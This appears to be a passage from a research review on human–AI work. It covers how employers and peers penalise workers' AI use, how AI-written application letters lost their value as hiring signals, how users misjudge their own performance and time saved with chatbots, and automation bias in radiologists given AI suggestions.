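To test whether the workers were right to expect a penalty, Almog had 93 of those he rehired act as evaluators. Each scored 20 real profiles of other returning workers, which showed their accuracy and AI use in the first job. A higher score made the evaluator more likely to be paired with that worker later, and evaluators earned more if their partner gave more correct answers, so they had a financial reason to care only about future accuracy.

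The people rating workers still penalised AI use. On a scale from 0 to 100, each percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by 1 point, and each percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points. Three extra switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. The penalty would be justified if heavy AI users did worse in the second job than their earlier accuracy suggested, but that job had only ten photographs per worker, too few to test this well.

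Almog's model of the worker's decision makes it possible to check whether avoiding the AI was worthwhile. A worker who wants the highest score should switch whenever

*p* ≤ *κ* − *λ*,

where *p* is the worker's confidence in the first answer, *κ* is the AI's accuracy and *λ* is the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. With *κ* at 0.85 and *λ* at 0.36, the cut-off is 0.49. A worker should reject the AI's answer only when at least 49% sure of their own, and each such rejection costs at most 0.36 of a correct answer.

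The workers gave up much more than that. They switched 4.3 points less often and lost 2.7 points of accuracy, or about 0.63 of a correct answer per switch avoided. By their colleagues' scoring, they gained about 1.5 points for using less AI and lost 2.7 for being less accurate. They would have looked better if they had ignored the penalty, unless the specialist disliked AI use much more than their colleagues did.

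Embarrassment can evidently make people avoid AI even when their careers are not at stake. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave the same kind of task to 220 people in the United States who had nothing to gain from making a good impression. They could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy, and all had to join a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won it. Half knew in advance that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. This half used the AI 4.5 points less and were 2.7 points less accurate than the other half. The drops were similar among the Upwork workers, who had a job at stake.

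In this study, participants from ethnic minorities reacted more strongly than white participants. The Upwork experiment had twice as many people and found no such difference, so the result may not be reliable.

### Lower pay for the same work

Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) ran 11 experiments with 3,846 participants for *The AI Penalization Effect* and found that people consistently paid workers less for using AI. Nine of the experiments used imaginary workers, such as a graphic designer making an advertisement for the participant's small business. The comparison group read nothing about AI.

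| Who received the money | AI not mentioned | Used AI | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, new to the business (imagined) | $48 | $36 | 25% |
| Designer, four years with the business (imagined) | $53 | $40 | 25% |
| Freelance designer, bonus (imagined) | $27 | $15 | 44% |
| Salaried designer, bonus (imagined) | $31 | $16 | 48% |
| Writer of a social-media post, bonus (real) | $3.27 | $2.28 | 30% |

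The last row comes from one of two experiments with real gig workers. Kim and colleagues paid 60 people to write a short post promoting a fictional coffee maker, some with ChatGPT and some without. They chose four posts of similar length and quality, then asked 140 other people to act as managers and divide a $1 bonus among the four writers. Kim and colleagues randomly labelled two of the writers as AI users, regardless of who had used ChatGPT. Those two received 35 cents between them, and the other two 65 cents.

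Seeing both labels side by side may have made the managers think that AI use was supposed to matter. So in the other experiment, 505 new managers each saw only one post and could award up to $5. They gave 30% less when they read that the writer had used AI. In both experiments, the writers received the average bonus the managers chose.

These managers had no future work to offer and were not risking their own money. The bonuses they gave show what they thought a writer deserved, which may differ from how able they thought the writer was. Almog's evaluators, by contrast, chose a partner whose accuracy would affect their own pay.

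Kim and colleagues tested whether people pay AI users less because they give them less credit. In one experiment, participants offered a designer $48 when they read nothing about AI and $37 when they read that the designer had used it. They also thought the AI user deserved less credit, which statistically accounted for about $6 of the $11 difference. But participants answered the questions about credit after setting the pay, so some may have been justifying their decision.

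In another experiment, some participants read that the company had always paid designers a $100 bonus for extra tasks, while others read that the designer's contract required it. The part of the cut explained by lower credit was about $27 without the contract and $17 with it. The contract's protection may have been small, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 40 cents to $20. Kim and colleagues expect freelancers and others without fixed pay to be most vulnerable to such cuts. In their experiments, however, salaried workers lost as much as freelancers when the contract said nothing about the bonus.

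Help from another person raised the pay that participants offered. They offered a designer $49 for working alone, $35 for working with AI and $54 for working with another designer. This fits the finding of Reif and colleagues that observers penalise help from AI but not from a coworker. A simpler explanation for the extra $5 is that participants may have thought they had two people to pay.

### When application letters stopped helping

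Employers can penalise AI use only when they know or suspect it, and in hiring they often cannot tell. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin explains that employers on Freelancer.com, another online marketplace, receive around 60 applications within minutes, so "it's really hard to figure out who is good and who is bad."

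Tailored letters helped applicants for small coding jobs less after ChatGPT's release than before it. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert analysed 2.7 million applications for such jobs between 2021 and 2024, using a language model to grade how well each letter addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, raising the grade by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15. Over the same period, the value of a one-standard-deviation improvement in the worker's reputation on the site rose from $28 to $46.

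The letters had been useful because they took effort. Workers who spent longer reading the advertisement and replying wrote better-tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. They spent only about a minute and a half on average, so even a small saving of effort could make the letters less informative. In April 2023 the site introduced an AI tool that writes a letter with one click. Its letters scored far higher than the old ones, and the more time workers spent on an application with the tool, the lower the letter scored. Time spent still predicted a good result after AI arrived, but employers cannot see it and could no longer infer it from the letters.

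Galdin and Silbert then estimated what the market loses if letters reveal nothing. They built a model in which abler workers find it easier to put effort into a letter, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and simulated the market without letters. The simulated employers see only a worker's asking price and a few facts such as reputation and country, which explain about 3% of the differences in ability. Abler workers also tend to ask for more, because doing the job costs them more, so competition on price favours less able workers.

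In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers as a whole are 4% worse off. Employers gain by less than 1%, because a 5% fall in wages more than makes up for the weaker hires. An employer may therefore have little reason to fix the problem, even though it harms able workers.

The simulation has two important limits. It removes all the information in letters, whereas in the data the letters' value fell by less than half. It also relies on estimates of workers' ability based on the effort they put into their applications, not on tests, so it covers only the kind of ability that a letter can show.

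### What employers used in place of letters

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the letter-writing tool using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the job advertisement. The tool helped weaker writers most, and according to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* this should make applications worse evidence. After the launch, the link between tailoring and employer contact weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

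The effect of tailoring a letter on the chance of a reply fell by 36% even among workers who did not use the tool, compared with 70% among those who did. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so they trusted all well-tailored letters less. A worker can therefore lose credit because other people use AI, and experiments that compare known users with non-users cannot detect this loss.

Employers relied more on workers' history on the site when deciding whom to contact, but not when making the final choice. The link between reputation and being contacted became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled and completed. This does not contradict the 5% fall in wages that Galdin and Silbert simulated, because real employers still got some information from letters, and the data cover only the first five months after the launch. GPT-4, a stronger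 version of the model behind ChatGPT, came out a month before the tool, so the tool may not explain all of the change in employers' behaviour.

Reputation is harder to fake than a cover letter, but newcomers have none. In Galdin and Silbert's data, people who had never been hired on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards, while a good work history became more valuable. A work history also shows only what the worker delivered, which may have been produced with AI.

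Other employers may try to identify the letters that people wrote themselves. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality letters written by humans. AI improved the weaker applicants' letters but did not get them more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to.

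Universities are considering a return to watching people work, which would give committees more evidence of what candidates can do unaided. Pal and Park report that a summit of mathematicians recommended giving less weight to the text of a doctoral dissertation and more to in-person assessment. A working group in theoretical computer science proposed that hiring committees read at most three works by each applicant and ask for a "chalk talk", in which the applicant explains technical work at a blackboard.

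### When AI skill is worth more

Some evidence suggests that working with AI raises pay. Kim and colleagues cite research linking greater exposure to AI with higher wages in Germany between 2010 and 2017, and a study of Indian job advertisements in which jobs requiring AI use offered higher pay. They also cite a study finding that monthly earnings fell by about 5% for Upwork freelancers in the affected fields after the release of tools such as ChatGPT, and another that found a 30% fall for freelance translators.

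The German and Indian findings are correlations, and both predate the coding agents of 2026. Jobs that involve AI may have paid better anyway, because the work is more technical or the firms are richer. Neither finding shows that an employer would pay more to one of two similar applicants for being better with AI. Some employers now seem to want this skill, as Google's trial interviews with AI suggest, but the interviews do not show how much more an employer would pay for it.

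A premium for AI skill and a penalty for AI use can coexist because an employer advertising for AI skills is buying future output, while a manager deciding on a bonus is dividing the credit for work already done. The experiments on pay also held the work roughly equal, which removes the main reason to use AI.

In the first experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants offered a designer $33 for a job of about an hour if the designer used AI, and $47 if not. A designer who used AI to finish in less than 42 minutes would still earn more per hour than one who took the full hour without it, as long as there was other work to fill the time saved.

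Another of their experiments found both effects at once. Participants imagined that their employees had become slightly more productive. When they read nothing about the cause, 79% would have raised the employees' pay, and 52% still would have when they read that new AI tools were mainly responsible. In this story the employer had supplied the tools, so participants had a fair reason to keep some of the gain. The result might be different for workers who had found the tools and learned to use them on their own.

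### Strangers and long careers

Most of the people in these studies were judging strangers. More than 99.9% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's data came from workers who had never worked for the employer they were applying to. The job in Almog's study took about half an hour, and the managers in Kim and colleagues' study saw one short post from each writer.

A manager who has worked with someone for years may also have seen how that person performs when the AI fails or the task is new. The penalty might then be smaller, as Reif has suggested.

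Two experiments tried to imitate a working relationship, and neither reduced the effect. Almog's reassurance did not persuade workers to use more AI, and participants who imagined a designer they had employed for four years cut the designer's pay by 25%, the same as for a newcomer. But neither experiment created a real working relationship. Participants had no memories of the designer's earlier work, and the specialist whom Almog reassured had never seen the freelancers work.

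Over a long career, a manager could also become more confident in a mistaken opinion of a worker. The worker's record will understate what they can do with AI if they keep avoiding its useful advice whenever the manager can see them take it, and will overstate what they can do alone if they use it secretly. Measuring how often this happens would require following the same workers and managers through several promotions and testing the workers with and without AI.

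## Experiments on how users judge their own competence

Experiments suggest that people who work with AI often misjudge how well they did, even though they ought to know which parts of the work were theirs. The invented doctor, who is right 80% of the time alone and 91.2% of the time with the AI, can illustrate three different mistakes. She overrates the joint result if she believes that she and the AI are right 97% of the time. She overrates her unaided performance if she believes that she would be right 90% of the time alone. And she overrates the time saved if she believes that the AI halves the time she spends on each case, when it really saves a tenth.

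Of the three beliefs, only the one about how well she performs without the AI would show that she has mistaken its ability for her own. Most of the well-known experiments on AI measured one of the other two.

### Search engines and knowledge "in the head"

*Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments in which some participants looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as the weather or American history. Those who had searched online gave themselves higher ratings.

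To check that people meant knowledge in their own heads, Fisher and colleagues also showed them brain scans with different amounts of activity and asked which would look most like their own brain while they answered. People who had searched chose scans with more activity. People's ratings of how well they could explain things rose even when their searches had found no answer. But nobody had to give the explanations, so we cannot tell how accurate the ratings were.

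In *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021), Adrian Ward had participants answer general-knowledge questions with or without Google. They then rated their own memory and thinking, and predicted how many questions they would get right on another quiz without outside help. Those who had used Google rated their memories higher and predicted higher scores, but did no better on the second quiz. When Ward slowed the search results down, the effect disappeared, perhaps because the wait gave people time to notice they did not know the answer.

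*Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments that replicated the finding about explanations. People who searched the internet for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

Internet access can also make people feel less knowledgeable. In *Answers at Your Fingertips* (2015), Ferguson, McLean and Risko asked people general-knowledge questions and found that those who could go online had a weaker feeling of knowing the answers and were less willing to offer their own. Timing may explain why this result differs from Ward's and Fisher's, since these participants judged their knowledge before looking anything up, while Ward's and Fisher's did so afterwards.

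### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of how people assess their own performance when using a chatbot. In it, 246 Americans attempted 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT beside each problem. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had got right with its help.

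The AI users got 13.0 questions right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who took the same test without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

A norm group like this can show roughly how much the AI helped, but it can't reliably show whether the AI made people overconfident. Its members came from a different study and might have differed in their motivation or in how they approached the test. Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 452 people, including a group who worked without AI. They also promised all participants a small bonus for accurately estimating their own scores.

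| | Actual score | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. In the first study, a statistical model estimated that the AI users' general overconfidence was about twice the norm group's. In the second, the same model showed no detectable difference between the two groups. The AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by similar amounts.

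The AI may have changed who was overconfident. On many tests, the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. This pattern still appeared in the raw scores of AI users in the first study, where the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. But such comparisons mislead, because some people score low through bad luck that their estimates cannot reflect, and someone who scored 16 out of 20 cannot overestimate by more than 4.

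The model tries to allow for this. A person with skill *θ* gets each problem right with probability *Φ*(*θ*), where *Φ* is the standard bell-curve function that turns a score into a probability. The person believes that this probability is

*Φ*((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*),

where *b* is the overconfidence shared by the whole group and *σ* measures how poorly people can tell their own skill. When *σ* is above 1, everyone's estimate moves towards the middle, which flatters weak performers most. The model put *σ* at 1.78 for the norm group and 1.01 for the AI users. With the fitted values, someone in the norm group who gets 6 problems right would guess 8.7, and someone who gets 14 right would guess 13.3. AI users with the same scores would guess 9.4 and 16.7, so the strong performer is now overconfident too. In the second study the difference between the groups was in the same direction but smaller,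 with *σ* at 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it.

AI users who rated their technical knowledge of AI higher overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so self-rated knowledge accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. General overconfidence alone could produce this correlation, because people who generally overrate themselves would overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test scores.

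Participants' confidence in an answer only weakly indicated whether it was correct. A participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer of their own than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time. The figure was 61% for people without AI, so their ability to tell the two apart was also poor, and AI did not noticeably reduce it.

### Confidence in wrong answers

ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time on the law-school problems, and participants may just have trusted it a little too much. A harsher test is to deliberately give participants wrong AI answers. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs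 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, some participants worked alone and others could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others. Participants who could consult it did so on about half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time.

| | Correct answers |
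|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and accurate | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of thinking for themselves. Some of this surrender was harmless, since people got more than half of the answers wrong without AI too. But wrong AI answers lowered the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points, so on at least 14% of the puzzles, people must have over-relied on AI and missed a solution they could have found alone.

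People with access to the chatbot were also more confident (77 on a scale from 0 to 100) than people without it (65). If that scale is read as a percentage, people without the chatbot were overconfident by about 20 points and people with it by about 26. The confidence of people with the chatbot did not fall noticeably when it had misled them more often.

An even larger gap appeared when people could decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI that nearly always got them wrong. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI were right on 28% of the questions and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. People who could ask the AI were right on 10% and rated their confidence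 at 76. They said "I don't know" on 1% of the questions, compared with 17% for people without AI.

This is the opposite of what Ferguson and colleagues found with the internet. It also happened when the AI's answer appeared on the screen without people asking for it, and the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%.

Both sets of experiments exaggerate the harm that AI does in ordinary use, because the researchers arranged for it to fail. Someone who has found a chatbot right nine times out of ten has good reason to be 76% confident in its next answer, but the participants were badly wrong about how reliable the AI was on these questions. The researchers didn't ask participants in either set how well they would have done without the AI, so they may have been confident in it without thinking any better of themselves.

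### Estimates of unaided ability

Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many problems they would solve without AI, and the answers are the best reason to doubt that users come to see the AI's ability as their own. In the first study, participants gave an average estimate of 11.6 out of 20 before the test, and the same average after working through all 20 problems with AI.

By contrast, participants greatly overestimated ChatGPT. After the task, they believed it would have scored more than 17 by itself, but it averaged 13.7. They also thought it would have done better alone than they had done with it. Most of the error in their estimate of the joint result could therefore have come from overrating ChatGPT.

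They probably overrated themselves as well, since people who took the test without AI scored 9 or 10. But the people in the second study who had just worked without AI thought they had scored 13.6, a larger overestimate. The comparison is rough because one group estimated its score on an imagined test and the other on a real one, but it doesn't suggest that using ChatGPT inflated people's views of their own reasoning.

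By contrast, in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), some participants played a board game with AI help and others without it, and then everyone played unaided. Those who had received help rated their success in the unaided play higher, although they did not reliably play better. This is closer to what Ward found with Google. But participants gave these ratings on a workload questionnaire after playing, so they may have been reporting how satisfied they felt rather than how good they thought they were.

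*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a confident AI stayed more confident when they no longer had it. This could lead someone to overrate their unaided ability without confusing the AI's work with their own.

Such confusion does occur, at least in memory. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that when an AI had produced an idea or the text that developed it, people were worse at remembering whether each had come from them or the AI. They had the most trouble when one had come from them and the other from the AI. When the AI had supplied only the idea, the odds of correctly remembering who wrote the text were 65% lower than when the person had done all the work. People also overestimated how well they remembered. Someone who forgets which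 ideas came from the AI cannot discount them when judging her own contribution, though she could also credit the AI with an idea of hers.

### A test for the LLM fallacy

The LLM fallacy is the mistake of taking AI-assisted work as proof of what one can do alone. It is still only a proposal. Kim and colleagues, who named it in April 2026, give examples from programming, translation and job applications, but say these are not controlled evidence. They also cite Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021), whose *Harder Than You Think* found that outside help can make people overconfident. That finding makes the proposal plausible but does not show that language models have this effect.

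Kim and colleagues suggest comparing people's opinions of their competence with and without AI, and varying how visible the AI's contribution is. A convincing version would assign people at random to do a series of tasks with AI or alone. Everyone would then predict their score on a similar task without AI, with a reward for accuracy, and go on to do it. If *P* is a group's average prediction and *S* its average score, the fallacy implies that

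*P*(AI) − *S*(AI) > *P*(alone) − *S*(alone).

These experiments need a group that works alone, because people overrate themselves even without AI. Participants in the law-school study without AI did so by nearly four points.

The inequality could also hold because people learned less while the AI was doing the work. Their scores would then be lower, and the gap would widen even if their opinion of themselves had not changed. The result would be evidence of the fallacy only if the AI group also predicted higher scores than the other group. A third group could use an AI that marked every sentence or line of code it contributed. If this group predicted lower scores than the ordinary AI group, that would suggest the inflation came from losing track of who did what.

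The unchanged estimate of 11.6 is evidence against the fallacy for multiple-choice problems, where people could easily see what ChatGPT had contributed. Many just pasted in the question and accepted the answer. The fallacy is more plausible when someone has revised an essay or program with AI over many rounds, and researchers most need to test it on such tasks.

### How much time AI saves

People can be right about their own ability but wrong about how much faster AI makes them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (May 2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues ran three studies with 2,691 people on very small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Some participants predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take. Others did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot.

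| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but overestimated the AI's. On the easier tasks, using the AI made them 10 seconds slower, mainly because writing the request took so long. They expected much less from human help, predicting that another, highly intelligent participant would save them only about 11 seconds.

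Using the AI did not correct the mistake. In the third study, people who had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone. They also disagreed more with the statement that working alone was faster. The tasks took less than five minutes, though, and participants had to type or paste them into a separate chat box. An assistant built into a document or code editor would avoid some of that delay. The study also compared the average prediction with the average time taken, so it shows that people were wrong on average but not how wrong any individual was.

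*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

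METR's later results make the original trial a poor guide to how useful AI is now. In a follow-up that began in August 2025 and was reported in February 2026, METR estimated that AI made programmers from the original trial 18% faster and newly recruited ones 4% faster, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The tools have also improved a great deal since then.

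The programmers' mistake about their own speed does not go out of date so quickly. They had just done the work and knew the projects well, yet they still got the direction of the effect wrong. One possible reason is that AI makes work feel easier. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people who used the chatbot for small tasks reported clearly less effort, although they saved hardly any time. Someone who judges speed by effort would conclude that the AI had made them faster.

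### Users who think too little of themselves

The same participants also made an error in the opposite direction, expecting small tasks to take more effort without AI than they did. On a seven-point scale, they predicted an effort of 2.66 for working alone, while those who worked alone reported 2.36. They accurately predicted the effort with AI. They underestimated themselves only mildly, but this kind of error could lead people to hand over work they would have found easy.

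Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the "AI ghostwriter effect" by Fiona Draxler and others, in which people did not feel full ownership of AI-generated text but still presented themselves as its authors. This weakens the case for the LLM fallacy, because people who feel that the words are not their own have less reason to take them as proof of their skill, whatever they tell others. It also means that a CV or a byline is weak evidence of what a user believes.

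People who overestimate their own competence may use AI too little. Koch describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated themselves tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. Almog's freelancers likewise kept many of their own answers when a more accurate AI disagreed.

### What improves calibration

The second law-school study offered participants a small bonus, 50 pence, for judging their scores accurately. AI users in that study still overestimated their scores by as much as those in the first study, which offered no bonus.

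Paying people for correct answers and showing them their mistakes works better. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Across all puzzles with AI available, they got 63% right instead of 50%, while their confidence did not reliably change. They became better calibrated mostly because their accuracy rose to match their confidence. Since they received the money and feedback together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

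Money alone had a smaller effect in the film experiments. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people before every question that a wrong answer would cost them 10 cents, those with AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI who faced the same penalty said it 41% of the time.

Changing how the AI responds may also help. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, April 2026) reported a trial with 85 participants, mostly students. Each used one of four chatbots to learn a concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins, in random order. One was a standard chatbot, another gave explanations in the voice of the student's more knowledgeable "future self", a third gave quizzes that contrasted competing answers, and the last gave hints.

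After learning the concept, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, while a researcher graded it at 1.90 out of 3. In the future-self group, the self-rating was 4.32 and the grade 2.36. With both scales converted to 0–100, the self-rating exceeded the grade by about 28 points in the standard group and about 4 in the future-self group. Eleftheriou and colleagues describe the future-self group as the best calibrated and even as somewhat underconfident.

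That conclusion is shaky because it rests on comparing averages for groups of about 21 people. If half the students in a group greatly overrated themselves and half underrated themselves as much, the group would look perfectly calibrated on average. The difference in grades on this task could also easily be due to chance. The evidence for hints is firmer, but it concerns learning. On the coin puzzle, students who received hints scored about 45% higher than users of the standard chatbot and did not report a higher workload.

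*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback intended to make people reflect on how they were using an AI assistant. People who received the feedback relied on the AI for whole answers less often and later did better without it. These changes in behaviour and skill do not show whether people also became better at judging their own competence.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers behind the law-school study, has suggested that people might judge themselves better if they had to send several messages instead of one. Most participants rarely sent more than one message per question, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. But involvement alone may not help much. In the first study, the 31 participants who described the AI as a partner overestimated their scores by about 5 points, compared with about 4 for the 145 who said they had relied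 on it heavily. The participants were not assigned to these ways of working, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The content of the extra conversation probably matters more than its length. Koch's review describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations from an AI made them more confident in its answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Another study in the review found that explanations can help people judge themselves better when they show where the AI's reasoning differs from the person's own. To make that comparison, people have to work out at least part of an answer before they see the AI's.

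## Controlled trials of professionals deciding with AI

Users often misjudge what they contribute to AI-assisted work, but researchers can measure it by scoring the professional alone, the AI alone, and the two together on cases with known answers. The joint score minus the professional's own score is what the AI added. The joint score minus the AI's score is what the professional added once the AI had given its answer, and in several trials it is negative. Doctors with a good AI often do better than doctors without one, but seldom better than the AI alone.

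### Counting bad advice followed and good advice refused

Researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately because a joint score does not show whether a professional trusted the AI too much or too little. To measure over-reliance, they plant wrong answers in the AI's advice and count how often professionals follow them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists reading breast images, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Under-reliance is measured by how often professionals reject correct advice.

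People also make mistakes without AI, so researchers need their unaided answers to the same cases too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a small experiment that collected these answers. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% on their own and only 39% with the AI. They would have missed about 29% of these cancers anyway, so relying on the AI accounts for roughly 32 percentage points of the 61% they missed with it.

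### Mammograms with false suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports the best-known experiment with planted errors. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

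| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures also give a rough measure of under-reliance. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience still gave the wrong grade in nearly a fifth of readings, so they must have rejected it. The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but they rejected correct ones almost as often.

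The radiologists' contribution, like the invented doctor's, depends on how accurate the AI is. If 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group would score about 71%, just above the AI's 70%, and the least experienced about 62%. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the most experienced radiologists kept the same habits, they would score about 80%, 15 points lower than if they accepted every suggestion. In practice, they might adapt to a better system.

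The experiment had no unaided readings, so it does not show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have graded correctly alone. Also, no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez adds that real systems make far fewer errors, and concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but not how much harm such advice does in routine screening.

Experience protected readers better against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI flagged something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced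 readers, it was 19 both with and without the AI.

The form of the advice may explain some of the difference. A mark on a brain scan shows the reader where to look, so an expert can inspect that spot and reject the mark, while a suggested grade for a whole mammogram doesn't point to any particular spot. Sánchez similarly argues that flags take little effort to verify, while checking a conclusion means redoing much of the original reasoning. But when the AI misses a cancer there is no flag to check, which may be why the British readers did so badly.

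Some of this deference has little to do with the advice coming from an AI. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, doctors received the same incorrect advice from either an AI or a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by about the same amount.

A type of AI tool can help patients overall even if its wrong suggestions do harm in an experiment. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez also reviews, researchers assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way, by two readers. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. The researchers did not score the AI alone, so they cannot separate the readers' contribution from the AI's.

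### Why accurate predictions may not help

Radiologists can also gain nothing from an AI that is more accurate than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists diagnose real patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged by agreement with the combined judgment of five highly experienced radiologists.

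Clinical histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not, on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards them. Predictions made with high confidence improved diagnoses, while uncertain ones made them worse. The predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but worsened the diagnoses of those who were confident.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

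A made-up case shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose that half of a group of patients are ill, and that a shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the odds of illness at 3 to 1, or 75%. If the AI also predicts 75% based on the same shadow, its prediction adds no information, and the probability stays at 75%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. If she also gives it only half the weight that separate evidence would deserve, she multiplies by √3 instead, which gives odds of about 5.2 to 1, or 84%. She still overestimates the probability of illness, even though she underweights the prediction relative to independent evidence.

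The AI's predictions can do harm because radiologists count the same evidence twice. Giving the predictions too little weight could, on its own, make them less helpful but never harmful. Simply urging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some diagnoses worse.

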